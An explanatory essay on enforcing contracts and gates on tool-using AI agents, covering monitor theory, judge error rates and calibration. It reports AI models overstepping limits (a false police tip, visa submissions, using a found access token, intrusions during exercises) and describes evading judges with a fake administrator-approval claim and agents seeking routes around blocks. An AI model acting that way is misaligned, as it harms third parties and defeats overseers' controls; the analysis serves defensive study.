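The gate could also require the agent to give a reason. Suppose `transfer` had a third argument, `reason`, and the honest assistant wrote "Boiler repair, invoice received, user asked me to pay". An assistant that was after the commission could write a similar sentence about the drain, and one deceived by planted text might write a false reason and believe it. The untrusted party writes this reason, and it is just another argument, so runs with the same reason still get the same verdict.

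A model's reasoning before it issues a call may reveal more than a reason it prepares for the gate. In the session that Ciliberto and colleagues invented, the agent openly reasons that it should book the hotel because Belvedere pays a commission, so anyone who read the reasoning would know the motive. But the family sees only the log of calls, and a formula can't interpret free text. Interpreting the reasoning requires a judge, a classifier that can be wrong.

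A model's beliefs about its situation may also be a poor guide to what it will do. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. They may have done so because they thought they were in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. The mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, and correcting it wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack.

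### What the contract still guarantees

The limits on `transfer` hold for all three purposes. If the gate sees every payment and reads the true state, no transfer exceeds 500, the total for one day never exceeds 1,000, and all the money goes to the three approved payees. Over n calendar days, with 12,000 in the account and no new income, the assistant can pay out at most:

min(12,000, 1,000 × n)

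Over five calendar days, the contract allows payments of up to 5,000. An assistant that paid out the maximum each day would empty the account in 12 days, after which the balance clause would block every payment. Because the contract counts calendar days, a 120-hour period starting at noon includes parts of six dates and allows 6,000.

These figures are upper limits on the money that leaves the account. The loss is smaller if some payments are for real bills, or if Hale returns the money or deducts it from its next invoice. The payee clause also makes some attacks pointless, because a stranger who wants to steal from the company gains nothing by sending its money to Hale unless the two are working together.

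How much the company can lose depends on how soon someone notices a problem. If staff review the payments every evening, the assistant can waste at most 1,000 before the review. If they review every five days, it can waste up to 5,000. Halving the daily limit would halve both figures, but on a day with two genuine bills of 400, the assistant could then pay only one.

None of this covers the cost of bills the assistant fails to pay, or anything it does with `send_email`. The contract can bound the loss from payments because each call includes an amount that the gate can add up, but a false statement in an email has no such amount.

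### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page described the homicide and included a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site gave no such description. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

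The tip ended up in spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting "a sensitive form on a real website" as one of four types of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

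Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and submitting "anything destructive". But the company acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

These were instructions to the model, not preconditions that a gate enforced, and enforcing them might not have helped. The reported submission involved no login, new account or purchase, and the model left the personal fields empty, so only the word "destructive" could have ruled it out. A false lead can waste investigators' time and distress a victim's family, but submitting it doesn't delete or damage anything in the technical sense. For a gate to block it, someone would have had to define "destructive" beforehand to include false statements to the police.

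Other preconditions could have stopped the tip, but each has a cost.

| Precondition | Would it have stopped the tip? | What else would it block? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits no forms | Yes | Every example task that ends with a form, such as a harmless enquiry about opening hours |
| The agent submits no forms to `.gov` addresses | No, because the form was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com | Harmless enquiries to government offices |
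| The site is not on a list of sensitive sites | Only if someone had listed this one | Harmless forms on the listed sites |
| The site is on a list of approved test sites | Yes, unless someone had approved this one | Forms on nearly all randomly chosen pages |
| A person has approved the submission | Yes, if that person read it carefully | Every submission in an unattended test |
| The text in the form is true | Yes, but the gate has no way to evaluate this clause | All invented example content |

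A limit on the number of submissions wouldn't have prevented the harm either, because a single submission caused it. Such a limit could have reduced the damage in another case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests also produced 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody had processed them when they were discovered. The rule about `.gov` addresses would probably have stopped all 20.

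The police, who receive the tip, can't tell such calls apart either. A real witness who wanted to remain anonymous could have sent the same words with the same empty fields. The two tips differ only in whether the sender saw anything, and the form can't show that.

Anthropic's side had an advantage here because it knew that the sender was a language model, which couldn't have seen anyone on a street. A gate could therefore safely refuse every form that asks for eyewitness testimony. But it would first have to recognise such forms among random web pages, where their wording and layout vary, and this again requires a judge unless a person has labelled the pages.

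According to Anthropic, Claude was apparently only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though further analysis may change this interpretation. If this interpretation is right, even a perfect detector of malicious intent would have let the tip through. The police had to deal with a false witness statement regardless of Claude's intent, and a mistaken second payment to Hale likewise costs the company 450 whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

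Some of the other actions that Anthropic disclosed would have been easier for a contract to detect. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. A precondition could require that requests use only tokens the developer gave the agent. This would have blocked the query regardless of the model's reasons, though it might also block ordinary pages that give a token to every visitor. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Stopping before submission is a clear enough boundary for a gate to enforce exactly.

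Anthropic's first response, cruder than any of these clauses, was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This prevents false tips from those evaluations but blocks every legitimate test that needs the live web. The company has also built tools that, when tried out, blocked all the disclosed cases. Because it already knew about those cases, this is weak evidence that the tools would block forms of the behaviour it hasn't anticipated.

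### Do enforced limits make intent irrelevant?

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that people have always cooperated without knowing one another's intentions, and that legal contracts and the institutions behind them make this possible. A company that breaks a contract may have to pay compensation, so even a selfish company has a reason to keep its word.

Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that enforcement has to prevent an AI agent from breaching a contract, whatever the agent's goals are. The law doesn't generally recognise an agent as a person who must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. Even if it did, a legal duty wouldn't by itself motivate the agent to comply, and compensation can't undo every harm. Ciliberto and colleagues don't think training can replace enforcement, because it can make compliance more likely but can't guarantee it.

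*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a similar position and lists practical advantages of explicit rules. People can see which rule caused a refusal, and engineers can check the rules against a specification. Tightening the rules never allows an action they already blocked, as long as their meaning stays fixed and the gate still enforces them correctly. Retraining a model to be more careful doesn't guarantee this.

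The police tip partly supports this position, since knowing the model's intent might not have helped. But it also illustrates the main objection, that nobody had written the clause that would have stopped the form.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield made the general version of this objection in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in some circumstances. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee and describe everything that may happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human contracts work anyway because law and culture supply implied terms. For example, a plumber who agrees to repair a boiler knows not to flood the kitchen, even if the quote doesn't mention it.

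This weakens the comparison with legal contracts. Strangers can rely on a short legal agreement partly because a court can later decide what it implied in a case neither side foresaw. A gate checks only the formulas it has and allows any call that satisfies them. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that turning the parties' intentions into a formal contract takes substantial work, and that enforcement can't fix a contract with the wrong terms. They propose reviewed templates for recurring operations such as payments and bookings. Templates should help the accounts assistant more than an agent that invents tasks on random websites.

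People also state limits in words whose meaning depends on context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions", and describes "sensitive" and "harmful" as beyond what formal policy languages can express. For example, the company includes its bank details in emailed invoices so that customers can pay, but it doesn't want the accounts assistant to email the same details to a stranger who asks for them.

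The company could replace "sensitive" with something checkable, such as a rule that its account number may go only to addresses on the customer list. The gate would enforce this rule exactly, but the rule only approximates what the company means by "sensitive". It would block the first invoice to a new customer, and it would let the number go to an existing customer whose mailbox a thief controls.

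To be sure that a formula captures an English policy, someone would have to show that the two agree on every decision in every situation the agent can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem. English is ambiguous, so any automatic procedure for comparing the two can give only a probable answer. The paper still favours a fixed gate over a model that reinterprets the English policy for each call, because the model's behaviour can vary and attackers can exploit it.

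Separating the largest possible loss from the expected loss resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose an honest assistant makes two payments of 400 a day, and one payment in 100 is a mistake. Its expected loss is 8 a day, or 40 over five days. Under the same contract, an assistant that wanted to waste the company's money could lose the full 5,000 in that time. The contract limits the loss to 5,000 whatever the assistant intends, but the company's expected loss within that limit differs 125-fold depending on the assistant's aims.

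If the company can afford to lose 5,000 between reviews, it can let the assistant use `transfer` without determining the assistant's purpose. It can't do the same for `send_email`, because a single permitted message could give a stranger the bank details or tell every customer to pay into the wrong account.

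## What can be guaranteed exactly and what only statistically

A gate can guarantee that no transfer exceeds 500, because a program can compare two numbers without error. Deciding whether an email reveals confidential information usually requires a fallible judge, so the gate can guarantee only that such emails will rarely get through. Some requirements cannot be guaranteed even with complete information about a call and all the calls before it, because they depend on what happens later.

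### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that monitors that watch a program's steps and can only stop the program can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows at some finite point in the run and cannot be repaired afterward. The daily limit is a safety property because once the assistant has paid out 1,100 in a day, no later call can make that day compliant.

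In one of Schneider's examples, a seller takes a customer's payment. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still deliver at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

A deadline lets the monitor detect the violation. "The seller delivers within 24 hours" is a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. The monitor could enforce a limit measured in the program's own steps. Similarly, the company could have the gate refuse every new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this distinction into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

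Restrictions on the flow of information fail for a different reason. Whether the bank details influenced an email depends on what the assistant would have written if the details had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that happened. Schneider notes that monitors enforce a stricter rule instead. FORGE, for example, blocks an assistant from sending any outside email once it has read both a stranger's text and the bank details.

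### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than stop the program can sometimes enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. They judged a monitor by whether it is sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy.

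Suppose every payment must eventually be confirmed. An edit automaton can enforce this policy by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, then releasing both. If no confirmation comes, it never releases the payment. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that this method works for renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to points where the run so far is acceptable.

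The method can fail when payments overlap. If each payment needs its own confirmation and the assistant always makes a new payment before the previous one is confirmed, the run may never reach a point where every payment has been confirmed. Ligatti and colleagues found the same problem with programs that must eventually release every resource they acquire.

Holding actions back works well when the monitor controls the whole exchange. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) placed monitors called edit automata between industrial controllers and the equipment they operate. The monitors suppress wrong commands from a compromised controller and can issue correct ones. The researchers tested them against five pieces of malware in a simulated water treatment plant.

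An agent's gate is usually in a weaker position. If "confirmed" means that Hale Plumbing acknowledges receiving the money, Hale won't confirm a payment that the gate is still holding. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example: a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. If "confirmed" means that a manager agrees, holding the payment works, but so does an ordinary precondition that requires the manager's approval.

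Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, class sending an email as an action that a monitor can suppress but can't insert. Agents also tend to need the result of one call before they choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved in 2003 that if a monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it sees the next, and the program can issue actions in any order, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions.

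### Ray's theorem for tool-using agents

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts these results to agents whose calls carry data and have irreversible effects. Ray's gate decides before each call whether to allow it. Unlike Schneider's monitor, it can block one call and let the agent continue. For any policy P that accepts at least one run, Ray proves:

a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

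| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The endless runs that the policy accepts |
| Good(P) | The finite sequences of calls that haven't yet broken the policy |
| T | The tests that the gate can apply to arguments and stored values, such as "equal" or "at most" |
| Π | Yes-or-no facts that the gate receives from outside and that are always correct, such as whether a payee is approved |
| RA[T; Π] | The sets of sequences that a program with the gate's kind of memory can recognise, using those tests and facts |

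The gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations it can recognise with its memory. "Enforce" means that the gate is both sound and transparent. Its memory consists of a fixed number of internal states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, including one for each key, such as each combination of supplier and day.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the program that recognises good sequences and blocks any call that would take the sequence out of Good(P). A blocked call has no effect, so the gate's memory does not change. Every sequence the gate allows is good, and it never blocks a compliant agent.

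Conversely, a transparent gate, which leaves acceptable runs unchanged, can't enforce any policy that isn't a safety property. One example is the policy that every payment is eventually confirmed. When the assistant issues a payment, the gate has to allow it, because a confirmation might follow and make the whole run acceptable. But if the confirmation never comes, the run breaks the policy and the gate can't take the money back. The same argument applies to every other non-safety policy, and letting the gate choose at random doesn't help. ContrAgent works within this limit by issuing a reminder about missing confirmations at the end of the session.

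The gate also needs enough memory to recognise Good(P). Running a sequence of calls through a working gate shows whether the sequence is in Good(P), because the gate blocks a call if it isn't. So if a kind of memory is too limited to recognise Good(P), no gate with that kind of memory can enforce the policy.

Ray also shows that allowing the gate to replace a call with a safe one doesn't let it enforce more policies, though it can make a block less disruptive. For example, the gate could save a forbidden email as a draft for the staff. In *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022) reached a related result for a logic whose formulas can compare data in a program's inputs and outputs. They can turn any safety formula in that logic into a monitor that only disables actions.

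Ray's theorem takes the facts in Π as given and doesn't cover delays, retries or other side effects of blocking a call. It also assumes complete mediation, meaning that every call goes through the gate, because a call that bypasses the gate isn't part of the sequence the gate checks.

### Can the policy ever block anything?

An engineer who wants to block amounts that are negative or above 500 might write `amount < 0 and amount > 500`. No number meets both conditions, so the rule never blocks a call. A policy that allows every sequence of calls is vacuous, and engineers would like software to warn them about such a policy before they install the gate.

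Ray proves that when rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can decide for every policy whether it can ever block a call. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so someone could write a policy that performs one step of a simulated program at each call and blocks only if that program halts. Deciding whether this policy can ever block a call would require solving the halting problem, which no general procedure can do. The gate can still enforce the policy, because it only has to carry out one step per call.

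The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, each rule compares one counter with a fixed number, and the counters for different suppliers don't interact. Two simplifications then make the number of cases finite:

- If the limit is 1,000, the checker can treat every total above 1,000 as 1,001, because the total will never come back down.
- If the rule treats every supplier separately and alike, the checker needs to examine only one supplier.

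For such policies, Ray shows that the problem is in PSPACE, so the memory a checker needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy, though checking may take a very long time. These policies include spending caps, rate limits, "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access". Counters don't need to be reset each day, because each day gets a new one, provided that a trusted clock supplies the date.

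A limit on payments minus refunds falls outside the class, because a refund lowers the counter. Counting payments and refunds separately doesn't help, since the rule would then have to compare two counters. The gate can still enforce the limit, but Ray's method can't check it for vacuity.

### The frontier between false blocks and misses

The theorem assumes exact answers to questions like "Is this payee approved?" No program can answer "Does this email contain personal data?" or "Does this payment serve the user's request?" as reliably. A judge typically scores each call, and the gate blocks calls whose score reaches a threshold. The gate can then block a compliant call (a false block) or let a violating call through (a miss).

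Suppose a judge sorts calls into three levels of risk, with these results on calls that people have already labelled:

| Judge's score | Share of harmful calls | Share of harmless calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

If the gate blocks only calls with high scores, it misses 40% of harmful calls and blocks 5% of harmless ones. If it also blocks calls with medium scores, it misses 10% of harmful calls and blocks 20% of harmless ones. If it instead blocks half of the medium-scoring calls at random, along with all the high-scoring ones, it misses 25% of harmful calls and blocks 12.5% of harmless ones.

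The company can't do better than this with the same three scores. To catch more harmful calls, the gate has to block another group, and it should start with the group that has the highest ratio. Blocking medium scores costs half a percentage point of false blocks for every point of harmful calls it catches, while blocking low scores costs eight. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics that Ray applies to gates. For a miss rate of at most β, the best achievable false-block rate is:

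roc(β) = the minimum of P(block | harmless), subject to P(allow | harmful) ≤ β

As β varies, these points form a frontier. No threshold, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can get below it. In the extreme case, a purpose leaves no trace in the call or the record, so every ratio is 1 and the scores don't help.

More information can lower the frontier, but only if the judge can use it. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text. In one case of each pair, the instruction behind the call came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance, or 50%. When the source was included, a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorized case as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter judge and 50% for a half-billion-parameter one.

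### Why most blocks can be wrong

Low error rates can still produce mostly wrong blocks when harmful calls are rare. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 calls, of which 5 are harmful, and the judge has a false-block rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. On average:

| Calls | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 995 harmless | about 50 | about 945 |

Only 4.5 of about 54 blocks are correct, or roughly 8%. At the same miss rate, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half of the blocks to be correct.

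A statistical check's miss rate matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If an exact clause forbids a transfer of 600, the gate will refuse it however many times the assistant requests it.

### Twenty-three judges compared

To see how well real judges discriminate, Ray had 23 models score 97 users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. Ray measured the probability that a judge scores a random attacker's goal higher than a random user's task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the models, this probability ranged from 0.660 to 0.858.

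Larger models weren't consistently better judges. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 0.813, and no other judge scored significantly higher. The judges may still differ, because for a typical pair the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more. Stronger models have appeared since Ray's study.

The judges had only the text of an instruction, with no tool call, conversation or source. Some attackers' goals look like ordinary requests on their own, so a judge with the full context might do much better. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would perform inside a gate.

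A judge's accuracy also depends on what it was built to detect. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in a set of 60 tool calls that Ray wrote or collected, with a false-block rate of 9%. On the AgentDojo instructions it caught only 54%, with a false-block rate of 10%. A request to forward a file may break a company's policy without containing anything a content filter would flag as harmful.

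### A certificate that may block everything

A company can choose the threshold so that the miss rate comes with a guarantee. The method, conformal calibration, needs a set of calls that people have already labelled as violations. Suppose the company has 19 of them and wants to miss at most 10% of future violations:

1. The judge scores all 19, and the company sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
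2. The company sets the threshold at the second-lowest score.
3. The gate blocks every call that scores at least that much.

If the next violation comes from the same population as the 19 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 positions relative to theirs, however poor the judge is. The violation gets through only if its score falls into one of the two positions below the threshold, so the chance is 2 in 20, or 10%.

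The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can give a higher miss rate. It also doesn't limit false blocks. With only nine examples, even a threshold at the lowest score leaves a 10% chance that the next violation falls below it, so the company couldn't use that threshold to certify a 5% miss rate. The method then sets the threshold so low that the gate blocks every call, which satisfies the certificate but makes the tool useless.

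Longer runs require more labelled violations. To keep the chance of any violation in a run of 20 calls below 5%, the standard method divides the 5% by 20. Each call is then allowed a miss rate of only 0.25%, which takes at least 399 labelled violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division, but the company then needs labelled runs that resemble future ones.

Ray's tests show that getting a certificate can mean blocking most of the users' tasks. With half of the 35 attackers' goals available for calibration, all 23 judges had to block everything to reach a 5% target. At a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of the attackers' goals, but it blocked 78% of the users' tasks.

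The guarantee can also fail when an attacker changes what the judge reads. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of eight of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma's rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. For two Claude models, the measured miss rate fell, though this may be due to chance.

If someone could prove that no such trick raises the miss rate by more than η per call, the chance of a violation in a run of H calls would be at most δ + H × η, where δ is the certified level. With δ = 10%, H = 10 and η = 5%, that bound is 60%. Ray knows of no method that establishes η for arbitrary rewording, and testing a few phrases can only give a lower bound on it.

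### Blocking changes what the agent tries next

Ray proves that logs from an agent running without a gate can't always predict how many harmful calls a judge would stop if it were gating that agent. Suppose two agents behave identically until a call is blocked, after which one gives up and the other tries a new harmful call. Their ungated logs look the same, so no analysis of those logs can reveal that the second agent needs more blocking.

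Ray then ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo attack scenarios, first without a gate and then with each of two judges:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks mainly because it blocked most calls. In one group of 560 scenarios, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the smaller judge still cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

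In a repeat of 389 scenarios, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block sometimes diverted the agent into a different attack. But some of these cases may be noise, since the number of successful attacks on the ungated agent in these scenarios changed from 45 to 38 between runs.

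The same effect could explain the "verifier tax" (Dantas et al.), the loss of safely completed tasks when agents look for ways around a gate.

A gate that remembers its own decisions can block fewer harmless proposals for the same chance of harm. In a two-step example that Ray solved exactly, the agent makes a second proposal if the first is blocked, and the second one's risk depends on how suspicious the first looked. To keep the chance of harm at 5%, a gate that remembered the first suspicion score had to block 0.55 harmless proposals per run on average, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and step, and 1.14 for a gate with a single fixed threshold.

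### An agreed procedure or a person

A company can avoid estimating a vague predicate by agreeing in advance on a procedure for deciding whether it holds. The hotel ratings in the travel contract by Ciliberto and colleagues work this way, and the gate can check them exactly. For the accounts assistant, the company could define "the repair is finished" to mean that a named inspector has signed a report.

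The procedure can still be wrong about the hotel or the boiler, but its errors no longer make the gate uncertain, because the parties have accepted its answer as the fact that counts. An agent also gains nothing by asking again, provided that the gate keeps the first answer. If a fallible judge gave an independent answer each time, an agent could repeat its request until the judge made a mistake.

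An agreed procedure suits recurring questions that someone can describe beforehand, such as how good a hotel is, but is less useful for an unexpected email. A person can consider circumstances that no procedure covers and can find out more, for example by phoning Hale Plumbing to ask whether the plumber came. The frontier applies only to rules that use the same information, so a person who makes that call can do better than any judge that reads only the invoice.

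Ray's results cover human approval only if the person always returns a safe decision, but people make mistakes. Suppose a manager reviews the 54 calls that the judge flagged in the earlier example, approves 98% of the harmless ones, and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The number of harmless calls blocked falls from about 50 to one. But the manager also approves 0.45 harmful calls on average, which raises the average number of harmful calls that get through from 0.5 to 0.95.

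In practice, the manager may do worse than that. About 11 in every 12 flagged calls are harmless, so approving a call is usually right, and a manager who does so for weeks may stop reading them. The gate can verify that the manager approved the exact call, but not that the manager read it. It makes sense to require approval only for rare calls where a mistake would be costly, such as adding a new payee.

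### Combining exact clauses with a judge

Exact clauses and a judge can share the work. If C₁ to Cₙ are the exact clauses and θ is the judge's threshold, the gate can use this rule:

allow ⇔ C₁ and C₂ and ... and Cₙ and score < θ

Schneider's analysis explains why this is safe. Monitors that work together enforce all of their policies, and blocking more actions never breaks a safety property. The judge can only narrow the set of calls that the clauses permit. If an attacker fools the judge every time, the company loses the judge's guarantee, but the contract still limits each transfer to 500 and each day's total to 1,000.

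Other ways of connecting the two don't preserve this guarantee.

| How the gate uses the judge | If the judge wrongly approves a call | If the judge wrongly objects |
|---|---|---|
| As an extra condition | The call must still satisfy every exact clause | The gate blocks a good call |
| As an override, so that its approval is enough | The gate can allow a transfer of 5,000 | The exact clauses decide |
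| As the source of a fact in a clause, such as "the user asked for this" | That clause is true when it should be false | That clause is false when it should be true |

The judge must also be unable to change the state that the clauses read, so the gate should add a payment to the day's total only after both the clauses and the judge have allowed it.

Extra blocking is harmless only for safety properties. If the company also wants a confirmation after every refund, a judge that blocks the confirmation causes the failure the company wanted to prevent. The same is true if the judge blocks a message that warns staff about a problem.

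Adding another judge may help less than it seems. If each of two judges misses 10% of harmful calls and the gate blocks whatever either one flags, the combined miss rate is 1% if their errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 10% depending on how many of the same calls they both miss. If each has a false-block rate of 5%, the combined rate is between 5% and 10%. Ray tested two judges on 34 attack goals that they had originally flagged, and found that a single rewording got past both on 41% of them.

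The guarantee from the exact part of the gate also holds however the agent reacts to a block. Ray's theorem covers every sequence of proposals, including those from an agent that looks for another route after each refusal. The judge's error rates apply only to calls like those they were measured on, and an agent that adapts may propose different calls.

For `send_email`, the company could combine an exact clause that permits only addresses on its contact list with a judge that looks for bank details and false claims. If the judge fails, a stranger still can't receive an email, but a customer could receive one with the wrong account number. The company could prevent this by letting the assistant send an email without review only if it uses a fixed template and every value filled in passes an exact check. A manager would have to approve any other email.
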